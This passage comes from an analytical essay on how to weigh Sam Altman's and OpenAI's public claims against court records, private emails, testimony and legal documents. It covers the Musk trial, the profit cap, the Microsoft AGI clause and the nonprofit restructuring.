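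Anthropic, by contrast, held Claude back until another company had released something similar. The three authors counted this as an installment cost and wrote that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off. They concluded that a company's deliberate signals can be obscured by things it did for other reasons.

That is milder than some accounts of the paper. The paper called the effect of the launch unintended, but The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* described it as accusing OpenAI of deliberately fuelling hype about AI.

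The comparison is limited to two companies and a few months. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director, told Axios (2023) that it was still unclear how well such signalling worked for companies. The evidence on Anthropic's motives also comes largely from Anthropic. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said holding back the first Claude was "very commercially expensive" and that the company feared starting an arms race. He may well be right, but making the claim committed Anthropic to nothing, nobody knows what Claude would have earned in 2022, and a new company may also have needed the time to prepare a public product.

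Altman reportedly objected more to the paper's effect than to its accuracy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI at the time. A person told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Star, that Altman worried criticism from a board member would look bad and might lead regulators to suspect deeper problems. In an email that The New York Times saw, he complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as an academic work.

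Altman had a point that a director's criticism carries extra weight, and signalling theory explains why. A director who criticises her own company is speaking against her apparent interest, so readers have more reason to believe her than to believe a competitor. That makes her criticism more damaging to the company and more useful to a regulator. The quarrel over the paper contributed to the board's dismissal of Altman the next month, although OpenAI disputed the directors' account of how he had handled the quarrel.

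### How costly signals mislead

A costly signal can turn out to bind the speaker less than it seemed to. Murdick recalled that Altman had often reassured governments by saying that OpenAI's board could fire him, and called this a costly signal. The board did have that power, but when it fired him he was back within five days, so the power constrained him much less than a listener might have assumed. Altman did not mention, and perhaps did not know, how hard it would be for the directors to make a dismissal last.

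A sender can also fake restraint while it gives up little by doing so. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state could make the promise, wait until it had the AI and then break its word. The penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed the gain to prevent this, and the gain might be enormous. Patell and Guest add that intentions change, partly because the people in charge do, so even a sincere signal can be worthless a few years later.

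Patell and Guest are writing about states, but both problems apply to OpenAI's charter. In 2018, breaking the pledge to stop competing would have caused a small laboratory some embarrassment and lost it little revenue. By 2026, honouring the pledge could have cost investors hundreds of billions of dollars, while the embarrassment of breaking it had probably not grown nearly as fast. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader who helped the United States by breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. OpenAI's investors might be just as forgiving if the company made money by breaking a promise to the public. Amodei described even Anthropic's delay as a "one-time overhang", not a standing policy.

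Audiences also misread signals, as OpenAI's rivals did when they mistook a research preview for the start of a race. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Reducible costs are especially ambiguous, because a company that expects its safety research to pay for itself would fund it even if it cared only about profit.

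### When the law puts a price on words

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into two groups. In one, people can withhold information but can't lie. In the other, which follows Crawford and Sobel, people can say anything without penalty. An executive selling shares falls between the two, because he can lie but may be penalized for it.

US courts don't hold companies liable for most sales talk, which they call puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable buyer or investor would rely on it. Shareholders usually can't win a lawsuit over a company's claim to value integrity, but they have a much better case if the company told them that a product had passed a safety test it had failed.

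A speaker can lose this protection by sounding too serious. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, an 1892 English case, a company had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. When a customer claimed the money, the company argued that the offer was a mere puff. The judges disagreed, partly because the company had also stated in the advertisement that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity, which they treated as evidence of a real promise.

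Forecasts get a different kind of protection from the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which gives companies a "safe harbor" from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and plans for new products. A company is protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors suing can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. But the safe harbor is open only to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. It therefore does not cover OpenAI as a private company, and would not cover its initial public offering.

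Altman could still express opinions in such a sale. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in offering documents is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would want. If OpenAI wrote that it believed it would have AGI by some date but didn't mention that most of its researchers disagreed, investors might have a case even if the belief was sincere.

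Liability becomes much stricter once a company sells shares to the public. Private investors can already sue over fraud, but under the main federal rule they have to show that the speaker meant to deceive them or was reckless. Buyers in a public offering don't have to show either to sue the company over an important falsehood in its registration statement, the document it files with the SEC. The chief executive has to sign that document and is personally liable for such falsehoods unless he can show that he took reasonable care to check it.

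The law also restricts how a company promotes its shares around an offering, so lawyers tell executives to say little. In 2011, just after the online discount company Groupon filed to go public, its chairman, Eric Lefkofsky, told a reporter that it would be "wildly profitable". Groupon had to add a passage to its filing telling investors not to rely on the remark, which would have been ordinary sales talk a year earlier.

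Under these rules, Altman has had a legal reason to be vague about OpenAI's finances since the company submitted its draft papers in June 2026, whatever he believes, so new caution is poor evidence that he has lost confidence. The warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence too, because omitting a real danger is much riskier for a company than listing a remote one. A specific claim about past revenue deserves more trust in a prospectus than in an interview, since a mistake in the prospectus could cost both OpenAI and Altman money.

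## Checking public statements against private records and testimony

OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so the best check on many of Altman's factual claims is what he and his colleagues wrote in private or said under oath. Much of this material became public through a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had helped fund into a business for their own benefit. Each side had to hand over relevant private papers, including emails, text messages and Brockman's journal, before the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

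The comparison suits statements of fact, but it takes some care because people also write privately to persuade colleagues, and they leave sensitive matters out. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but "would prefer not to put either of those in email", according to messages that OpenAI (2024) published. Documents from 2017 have one advantage over testimony from 2026 because their writers did not know what the lawsuit would be about. With both kinds of evidence, a reader should find the whole exchange and its date. It then helps to judge separately whether the speaker's words were false and whether they left the listener with a false belief.

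### The nonprofit and the plans for a for-profit company

The private record supports most of what OpenAI told the public in 2015. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, includes a May 2015 message in which Altman told Musk that probably nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In November Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit. Musk thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, but they went ahead with the nonprofit. OpenAI's announcement in December that it would work free of any need for financial return matched the organisation its founders had set up.

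The $1 billion in pledges looks worse in hindsight. In notes from November 2017, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman recorded Musk complaining that he had supplied 70% of the cash and that people named on the website had not contributed. Bloomberg Government reported that Musk testified he gave about $38 million in all, and Altman that he gave $3.75 million at the start. The announcement may have been accurate at the time, because a pledge is only a promise to give, but anyone who thought the laboratory had $1 billion to spend was wrong.

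By the summer of 2017 the founders had changed their minds about the nonprofit. On July 21 Brockman emailed Musk that OpenAI should remain a research nonprofit until the end of the year and in 2018 become a for-profit company that combined AI research with hardware. In September Musk arranged for a public benefit corporation to be registered for the purpose, but he wanted a majority of the shares and control at the start, and the others refused.

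Musk broke off the talks on September 20. He wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others had made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he would be a fool paying for their startup. Altman replied the same day, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

Less than seven weeks later, Altman was discussing a for-profit alternative. According to Brockman's notes of November 6, Altman told Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who became OpenAI's chief scientist, that if they would not be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He described his own views as weakly held. His September message could still have been true, since a person can like one arrangement and accept another. But Musk could easily have concluded from it, wrongly, that the for-profit idea was dead.

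Outsiders knew much less than Musk did. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, about 20 months after Brockman's email. In between, the founders considered raising $10 billion by selling a digital currency, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. Altman also worked on another way to raise money. In a January 2018 email, Brockman told Musk that there was an appetite for donations but a "very large appetite for investments". He also called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool and wrote that to keep it, they must try their best "to remain a non-profit".

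OpenAI says it made the change because building AGI turned out to need billions of dollars, more than donors would give. The emails support this explanation and show the founders working through the problem before they had settled on an answer. A company does not have to announce every structure it considers, but people who donated to OpenAI or joined it in 2018 because it was a nonprofit would have wanted to know that its leaders doubted it could stay one.

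### Reading Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers relied heavily on Brockman's entries for November 6, 2017. He wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were setting up a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie".

In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused OpenAI's request to decide the case without a trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) quotes her order, in which she wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". She also cited evidence that Altman and Brockman had committed to the nonprofit structure in conversation with Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI. At that stage a judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably side with the person suing, so she did not find that anyone had lied.

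OpenAI published longer passages in reply. It said that Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and signing an agreement not to poach staff. On this account, Brockman was working out why he could not honestly accept, and neither man ever accepted. The wording fits that explanation well, as it shows Brockman refusing to say something because it might turn out to be untrue.

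Another line is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's position that the two men's preference was no secret and that they had shared it with Musk. Brockman imagined a "very nasty fight" over a conversion and wrote that Musk would be correct to say they "weren't honest with him in the end", because they still hoped to set up a for-profit company without him. If they had told Musk their preference, it is odd that Brockman expected the accusation to be correct. But he was writing about a future he feared, and a few paragraphs later he wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

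Altman's and Brockman's statements to Zilis therefore matter more than Brockman's private notes. OpenAI denies that anyone told Musk they had accepted his terms. That could be true even if both men assured Zilis that they were committed to the nonprofit, because they could have done so without agreeing to the board seats.

Copying errors can also change what the journal appears to show. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* quoted Brockman as writing that he and Sutskever truly wanted the b-corp and "it's super clear how we get there". In OpenAI's text, he wrote that it was "not super clear", so the missing "not" made his uncertainty look like a plan. OpenAI isn't neutral either, and its version marks a cut in the middle of the entry, so a full court exhibit is better than either side's selection.

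### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

At a 2023 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, Republican Senator John Kennedy asked Altman about his pay. Altman testified, "I have no equity in OpenAI," and added that he was paid enough for health insurance. Kennedy advised him, "You need a lawyer," according to iWired News' *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn* (2026).

Three years later, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo challenged that answer in court. Altman confirmed that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator's investment in the company. OpenAI's web page about its structure had already disclosed this interest in 2023, describing the Y Combinator fund's investment as small, so iWired News was wrong to call Altman's testimony his first admission of it.

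Whether Altman's answer was false depends on what "have equity" means. It was true in the sense that someone with a share in a fund does not own the companies the fund invests in, and Altman has often said more carefully that he has no direct stake. But the exchange was about what he got out of OpenAI, and a senator would naturally have concluded that he would gain nothing from its growth. Altman could have prevented that mistake with one more sentence. The later disclosure makes it less likely that he planned to hide the stake, though it did not correct what he had told the Senate.

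Altman could also benefit from OpenAI without owning any of it. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked him for the company's policies on conflicts of interest. James Comer, the committee's chairman, cited a newspaper report that Altman had proposed an OpenAI investment of about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had invested $375 million of his own money in 2021. The deal would have valued Helion at around $35 billion, more than six times its earlier value. Comer was repeating press reports and asking for documents, so his letter does not establish that Altman did anything improper. If the report is right, however, Altman's lack of direct OpenAI shares did not rule out his profiting from OpenAI's decisions.

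Altman's lawyers objected to this part of the trial, accusing Molo in a legal brief of presenting "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. Altman himself confirmed the Y Combinator interest, so that claim is substantiated.

### The exit agreements

In a 2024 post about departing employees, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also wrote that he had not known about the threat to do so, but should have.

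Kelsey Piper of Vox then reported on the incorporation papers of the company that holds employees' equity. They gave OpenAI broad power to take shares back from former staff, and Altman had signed them in April 2023. His signature proves that he had an opportunity to learn about this power, but he may still not have known, since chief executives sign long legal documents without reading every clause and lawyers may not have pointed this one out. An email or a draft in which someone explained the clause to him would be much stronger evidence that he knew.

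His claim that OpenAI had never used the power held up better. Piper found the threat in the documents but no case in which the company had carried it out. OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. The threat could still harm employees, because anyone deciding whether to sign had to go by the contract and could not have known that OpenAI would never enforce it.

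### Why the board dismissed Altman

Altman's assurance that OpenAI's board could fire him proved literally true in November 2023, when the board fired him. *The Weekend OpenAI Almost Broke* (Harrison, 2023) quotes the directors' announcement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

That is also a claim of fact, but outsiders could not check it because the directors gave no examples. Toner gave some in a 2024 podcast interview. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. At the trial, Altman testified that he had never received money from the fund and had run it temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity (Lopatto, 2026). His explanation does not address Toner's complaint that he kept his ownership from the board.

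Several of Altman's former colleagues repeated the general accusation under oath. Former directors described a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". The Mendocino Voice reported that Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, were among those who testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said in video testimony that he had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Sutskever testified that he had spent months collecting evidence of what he considered a pattern of deception.

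Altman denied it. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and blamed misunderstandings, saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*. He also called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

These witnesses are not fully independent, because Sutskever sent the other directors his memos before they voted. Murati's account of how Altman treated her adds more than another director's opinion of the same memos would. Sutskever later voted to bring Altman back and said he regretted the dismissal, but he could regret it, especially after a staff revolt, without having been wrong about the reasons.

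Some of the distrust also long predated the dispute. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Altman that they had not been able to "fully trust" his judgments during the negotiations with Musk. They said they did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and that his stated reasons had changed. In the same email they praised him for standing up to Musk when they had not, and admitted that they had not told the full truth themselves. The email is useful evidence because nobody was then trying to remove Altman or running a rival company.

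### The law firm's review and the New Yorker investigation

The law firm WilmerHale conducted an outside review as part of Altman's return. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found that trust between Altman and the earlier board had broken down, but that his conduct did not require his removal.

OpenAI published no report. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated Altman for 18 months for an article that *The New Yorker* published in April 2026. In an interview on the podcast Offline, transcribed as StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026), Marantz said that apparently nobody had ever written a report and that this seemed intentional. Sources had asked the two journalists why anyone would create a paper trail that could cause complications if the review was going to exonerate Altman anyway.

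A more ordinary explanation is that companies sometimes ask lawyers to report orally because a written report may surface in a lawsuit, and OpenAI had good reason to expect lawsuits. Either way, outsiders cannot check WilmerHale's conclusion because they cannot see which accusations it examined or how it assessed them. The directors' original announcement also gave a conclusion that outsiders could not check.

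Farrow and Marantz had far more material than most writers on OpenAI. According to Farrow in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, they interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents. They also spoke to Altman more than a dozen times. The documents included Sutskever's memos and notes that Amodei kept while at OpenAI. Their article described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", a phrase quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

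Marantz said they had not found one simple piece of damning evidence, and that if it existed, people would already have known about it. The complaint was that Altman told contradictory stories to different groups inside and outside the company. Marantz thought that any one of these details might look minor for a chief executive, and that they were significant only when taken together.

An accumulation of examples like this is hard to weigh, because twenty descriptions of the same three meetings would be much weaker evidence than twenty independent examples. Amodei and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI, which gives them a reason to think badly of Altman, although their notes date from before they left. Marantz said that he and Farrow had also relied on former employees who had not joined a rival.

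Altman's reply to the two journalists was partly a concession. By Marantz's account, he said he had at times been too much of a people-pleaser and too averse to conflict, and that he would work on it. AI Directory's *Report questions Sam Altman leadership responds publicly* mentions that he also responded in a blog post. Conflict avoidance is a plausible explanation for contradictory stories, and a kinder one than deliberate manipulation. But if Altman tends to agree with whoever is in the room, whatever his reasons, his agreement is weak evidence of what he will do.

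### What the Musk verdict left undecided

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form. Their finding ended both remaining claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explained that the jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day.

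The verdict therefore did not decide whether the founders had promised Musk a lasting nonprofit, whether they broke such a promise, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unfairly. Even if the jury had gone further, it would not have ruled on fraud, because Musk had dropped his fraud claims on the eve of the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). No one asked the jurors to decide whether Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 or deceived his board. Molo raised those matters to persuade them not to believe Altman as a witness.

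Both sides have since overstated the outcome. OpenAI says on its website that a jury found against Musk "after carefully weighing all the evidence over a number of weeks". The jury did find against him, but it answered only a question about timing, and a reader would probably take OpenAI's sentence to mean that the jurors had considered his accusations and rejected them. Musk overstated the outcome even more, in his own favor. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), he wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that only the date was in dispute, but no jury has found that they did. Musk said he would appeal.

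The trial's exhibits and testimony are more useful than its verdict for judging Altman's honesty. The trial put private messages from 2017 on the record. Altman had to confirm his indirect interest, and his former colleagues had to repeat their accusations under oath.

### From checkable claims to uncheckable ones

Altman's literal words hold up fairly well in these cases. He had no direct equity, the board could fire him, and Piper found no case of OpenAI taking back vested shares. The conclusions a listener would naturally have drawn from his words are much less reliable. A sensible rule is to accept what Altman specifically says unless a record contradicts it, but not to rely on what he seems to imply until he or a document confirms it. If Kennedy had asked whether Altman had any direct or indirect interest in OpenAI, Altman could not have answered the question by addressing only direct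 equity.

The same caution should apply to similar claims that nobody can check, such as Altman's accounts of his own motives or his assurances about what he would give up for safety. These resemble the equity answer because a generous interpretation helps him and the listener can't see the rest of the facts. His AGI forecasts are different because even an honest person can forecast poorly, so the equity answer is almost no guide to when AGI will arrive.

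The right size of the discount is uncertain, partly because lawyers and journalists picked these examples for looking bad. If a chief executive makes 1,000 checkable statements in a year and five are misleading, a report containing only those five will make him seem far less reliable than he is. The examples could also make him seem more reliable than he is, because people have more reason to be careful when a record could expose them. Someone who chooses his words narrowly about his shareholdings may take more liberties when describing his intentions.

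Even a reader who heavily discounts Altman's assurances should only move towards uncertainty about them. If the reader would believe a typical executive's assurance with 80% confidence, Altman's record might reasonably lower that to 60%, though the exact figure is a matter of judgement. It would not justify 20%, which would mean treating his assurance as evidence that the opposite is true, because someone who tells people what they want to hear will often be telling them the truth.

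## Reading the documents that limited profit and gave the nonprofit control

An attorney general or a court can hold OpenAI to a document it has signed, whether or not Altman was sincere about it. The company's legal documents are therefore a better guide to its obligations than his assurances are. They are a weaker guide to what it wants, since companies also sign agreements to satisfy investors and regulators, and most agreements include a way to change them.

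It therefore helps to find out what a term requires, who can change it, and what those people did once it became expensive. Suppose a company promises a charity a tenth of any annual profit above $1 billion, and its directors can cancel the promise. Keeping the promise proves little in a year when profit is $200 million, because the company owes the charity nothing. If profit reaches $3 billion, the promise costs $200 million, and the directors' decision to keep or cancel it is good evidence of how much they care about the charity.

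### The charter and the profit cap

OpenAI's 2018 charter is a statement of principles that the company wrote for itself. In it, OpenAI said that its pledge to stop competing with another project and start helping it might typically apply once that project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, and would itself judge whether the other project was safe enough and shared its values. The pledge also covers only a project that nears AGI before OpenAI does, so it requires no action while OpenAI's leaders believe they are ahead.

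The charter gained some legal force in March 2019, when OpenAI set up its capped-profit company. According to OpenAI, all investors and employees signed agreements stating that the company's duty to the charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on payouts or other decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

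The profit cap limited each investor's return to a multiple of the original investment, agreed with OpenAI. Anything the stake would have earned beyond that went to the nonprofit. The multiple for the first round was 100, so, as TechCrunch calculated at the time, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the nonprofit would have received the other $2 billion.

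Very few investments return 100 times the money, so at first the cap cost investors little. TechCrunch reported a worry that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups. The cap became expensive later. For an investor who bought in when the company was worth $3 billion, it would start to limit returns at a valuation of $300 billion, ignoring dilution from new shares. When OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025, the business was worth about $500 billion, based on the price it put on the nonprofit's shares.

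Later investors accepted lower multiples, as OpenAI had predicted in 2019. An online post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes Altman saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". Evidence from the Musk trial supports him. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 included a target return of $92 billion on about $13 billion, or about seven times the investment.

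But California Insider reported from the trial that Microsoft's limit would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received the full amount. If OpenAI paid nothing in the meantime, four such increases would lift $92 billion to about $191 billion, and ten would lift it to about $570 billion, even before inflation. OpenAI's 2019 announcement didn't mention any such increase. Anyone relying on the announcement and on Altman's 2021 remark would have thought the cap was getting tighter, when OpenAI had agreed to raise its largest investor's cap every year from 2025.

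### A donation and a soft promise

OpenAI also warned investors in the capped-profit company's operating agreement, which TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes. It told them that they could lose everything they put in and would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It added that money might not matter in the same way once AGI existed. The company might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could reinvest everything it earned.

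Altman's "soft promise" in a 2019 interview, to ask an AGI how to earn investors a return, was more encouraging than the agreement. Neither entitled anyone to a return, so they don't flatly contradict each other. But someone who heard only the interview would have expected OpenAI at least to try to repay its investors, which the agreement didn't require. In a dispute, a court would have looked to the agreement. Altman also assumed that a return would still be worth having after AGI, which OpenAI's lawyers were careful not to do.

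The warning is some evidence that OpenAI took its talk of AGI seriously. Lawyers routinely warn investors that they may lose their money, but not usually that money may stop mattering, and a line like that could have put off investors OpenAI needed. It doesn't seem to have put off Microsoft, whose directors received a memo in January 2023 that included the $92 billion target. The target suggests that Microsoft didn't think of its investment as a donation. Today's shareholders hold ordinary stock in a different company, so the old agreement no longer describes what they bought.

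### The AGI clause

Microsoft had a license to use and sell OpenAI's technology. According to the OpenAI page quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms excluded any system that OpenAI's nonprofit board determined to be AGI under the charter's definition. TechRepublic described a harsher version, in which Microsoft's existing licenses would also end.

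This let the nonprofit's directors keep an AGI off the market if they thought selling it would be dangerous or unfair, and Microsoft could not release it under its own license. The clause also gave the companies a reason to argue about whether AGI had arrived, because OpenAI could gain by declaring it early and escaping its partner, while Microsoft would gain by insisting that it had not. The charter's definition would not have settled the argument, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a system outperforms people at "most economically valuable work".

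OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a financial test in 2023. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a summary of reporting by The Information that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* described the same report as requiring these profits in addition to outperforming people at most commercially valuable work. If profit was the only test, an AI that did nothing but design one hugely lucrative drug could have counted as AGI. Neither company has published the agreement.

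The $100 billion figure looks less arbitrary next to Microsoft's $92 billion target. The similarity suggests that Microsoft would lose its access only when OpenAI had a system that could generate enough profit to pay Microsoft in full. The system would not need to have earned anything yet, so someone would still have had to estimate its future profits. But OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so an early declaration of AGI would have been hard to defend.

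In October 2025 the companies rewrote the clause so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that nobody had explained how the panel would work or which definition it would use. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, Fortune (2025) reported. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would now include AGI, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. So the nonprofit gave up its sole authority to decide when AGI had arrived and its power to keep AGI from Microsoft. OpenAI also committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft supported the reorganisation, gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute and accepted that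 it would have no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that they had not changed their contract's definition of AGI or the process for determining whether it had been achieved. Two months later, they replaced most of the terms that depended on AGI with fixed dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total limit, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's license would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider.

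Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. He is probably right, though Microsoft's announcement never mentions AGI and doesn't explain what happened to the separate rights to research methods. The change made business sense, because a contract worth many billions of dollars should not depend on a word that the two sides can't define, and fixed dates let both of them plan. The February statement accurately described the contract at the time, but it was a poor guide to how long those terms would last.

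### The plan to separate the business from the nonprofit

In September 2024, news broke that OpenAI might end its nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9. Under Delaware law, she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

OpenAI set out its plan that December in a post subtitled "a stronger non-profit supported by the for-profit’s success". A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. OpenAI (2024) argued that the nonprofit would be better funded and better able to pursue the mission. But according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the plan would have stopped the nonprofit from overseeing the company's for-profit activities.

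OpenAI dropped that part of the plan on May 5, 2025, after what Delaware called "engagement and prompting" from Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Ten days later, in a letter to Bonta about a petition from its critics, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it was complying with the law and that many of the petition's arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". OpenAI could have believed that it would win in court and still preferred to settle. The nonprofit's continued control is weak evidence of what Altman wanted, because his preferred plan would have ended that control and two law-enforcement officials were pushing to keep it.

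The nonprofit also got a better price. In January 2025 its expected stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI later said the stake would be worth more than $100 billion. When the deal closed on October 28, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, slightly less than Microsoft's. The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of almost 17% a year.

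### What Delaware and California required

The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the reorganisation in exchange for about 20 commitments. Delaware listed its conditions in a public statement, and OpenAI signed an agreement with California, published as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). These are the most important terms:

- The foundation alone appoints the directors of the business, and it can remove them. This power comes with a special class of stock, called Class N.
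- On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend meetings of the business's board but is not a member of it.
- Within a year, a second foundation director had to serve only on the foundation's board.
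- The business must publish the charter and report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the business, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside the state.

The exact wording is weaker than a summary can make it sound. The memorandum entitles Bonta to notice of a new mission or a change of control, but gives him no veto. He would have three weeks to study the change, at the foundation's expense, and decide whether to go to court. OpenAI promised that the nonprofit's mission would stay the same "as of the Recapitalization", which covers the day of the deal but not necessarily any time afterwards. The foundation keeps control only while it holds the Class N stock, which its board can give up.

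Shareholders also have some power over the board. Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. The foundation could appoint replacements, but a director who often put the mission before profit might not stay on the board for long.

### Did the mission survive?

OpenAI argues that its mission now has both legal protection and money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit remained in control and had gained "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He had a point about the timing, because under the profit cap the nonprofit might have waited decades for a large payment, or never received one. At the end of 2025, the nonprofit's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About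 $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, though it has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

The best evidence that the nonprofit's control is real is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial. He said his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), which is usually critical of OpenAI, counted this as compliance with the agreements. The testimony also partly answers Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether it did so before or after the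 reorganisation.

The critics' strongest evidence is a comparison with 2019. Investors agreed then that the charter came before their financial interests in every decision. Now the business's directors must put the mission first only on safety and security, and can weigh it against profit in decisions about prices, advertising or lobbying. The nonprofit has also lost its right to govern AGI, which Not For Private Gain called "a poignant loss" because OpenAI had set up its business to pay for that.

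Ending the profit cap would cost the nonprofit most if AGI made a few people enormously rich, the outcome OpenAI's founders had worried about. Suppose the old caps entitled investors and employees to $300 billion in total. If the business eventually paid out $350 billion, the nonprofit would get $50 billion under the caps and $91 billion from a 26% stake. If the business paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4.7 trillion under the caps and $1.3 trillion from the stake.

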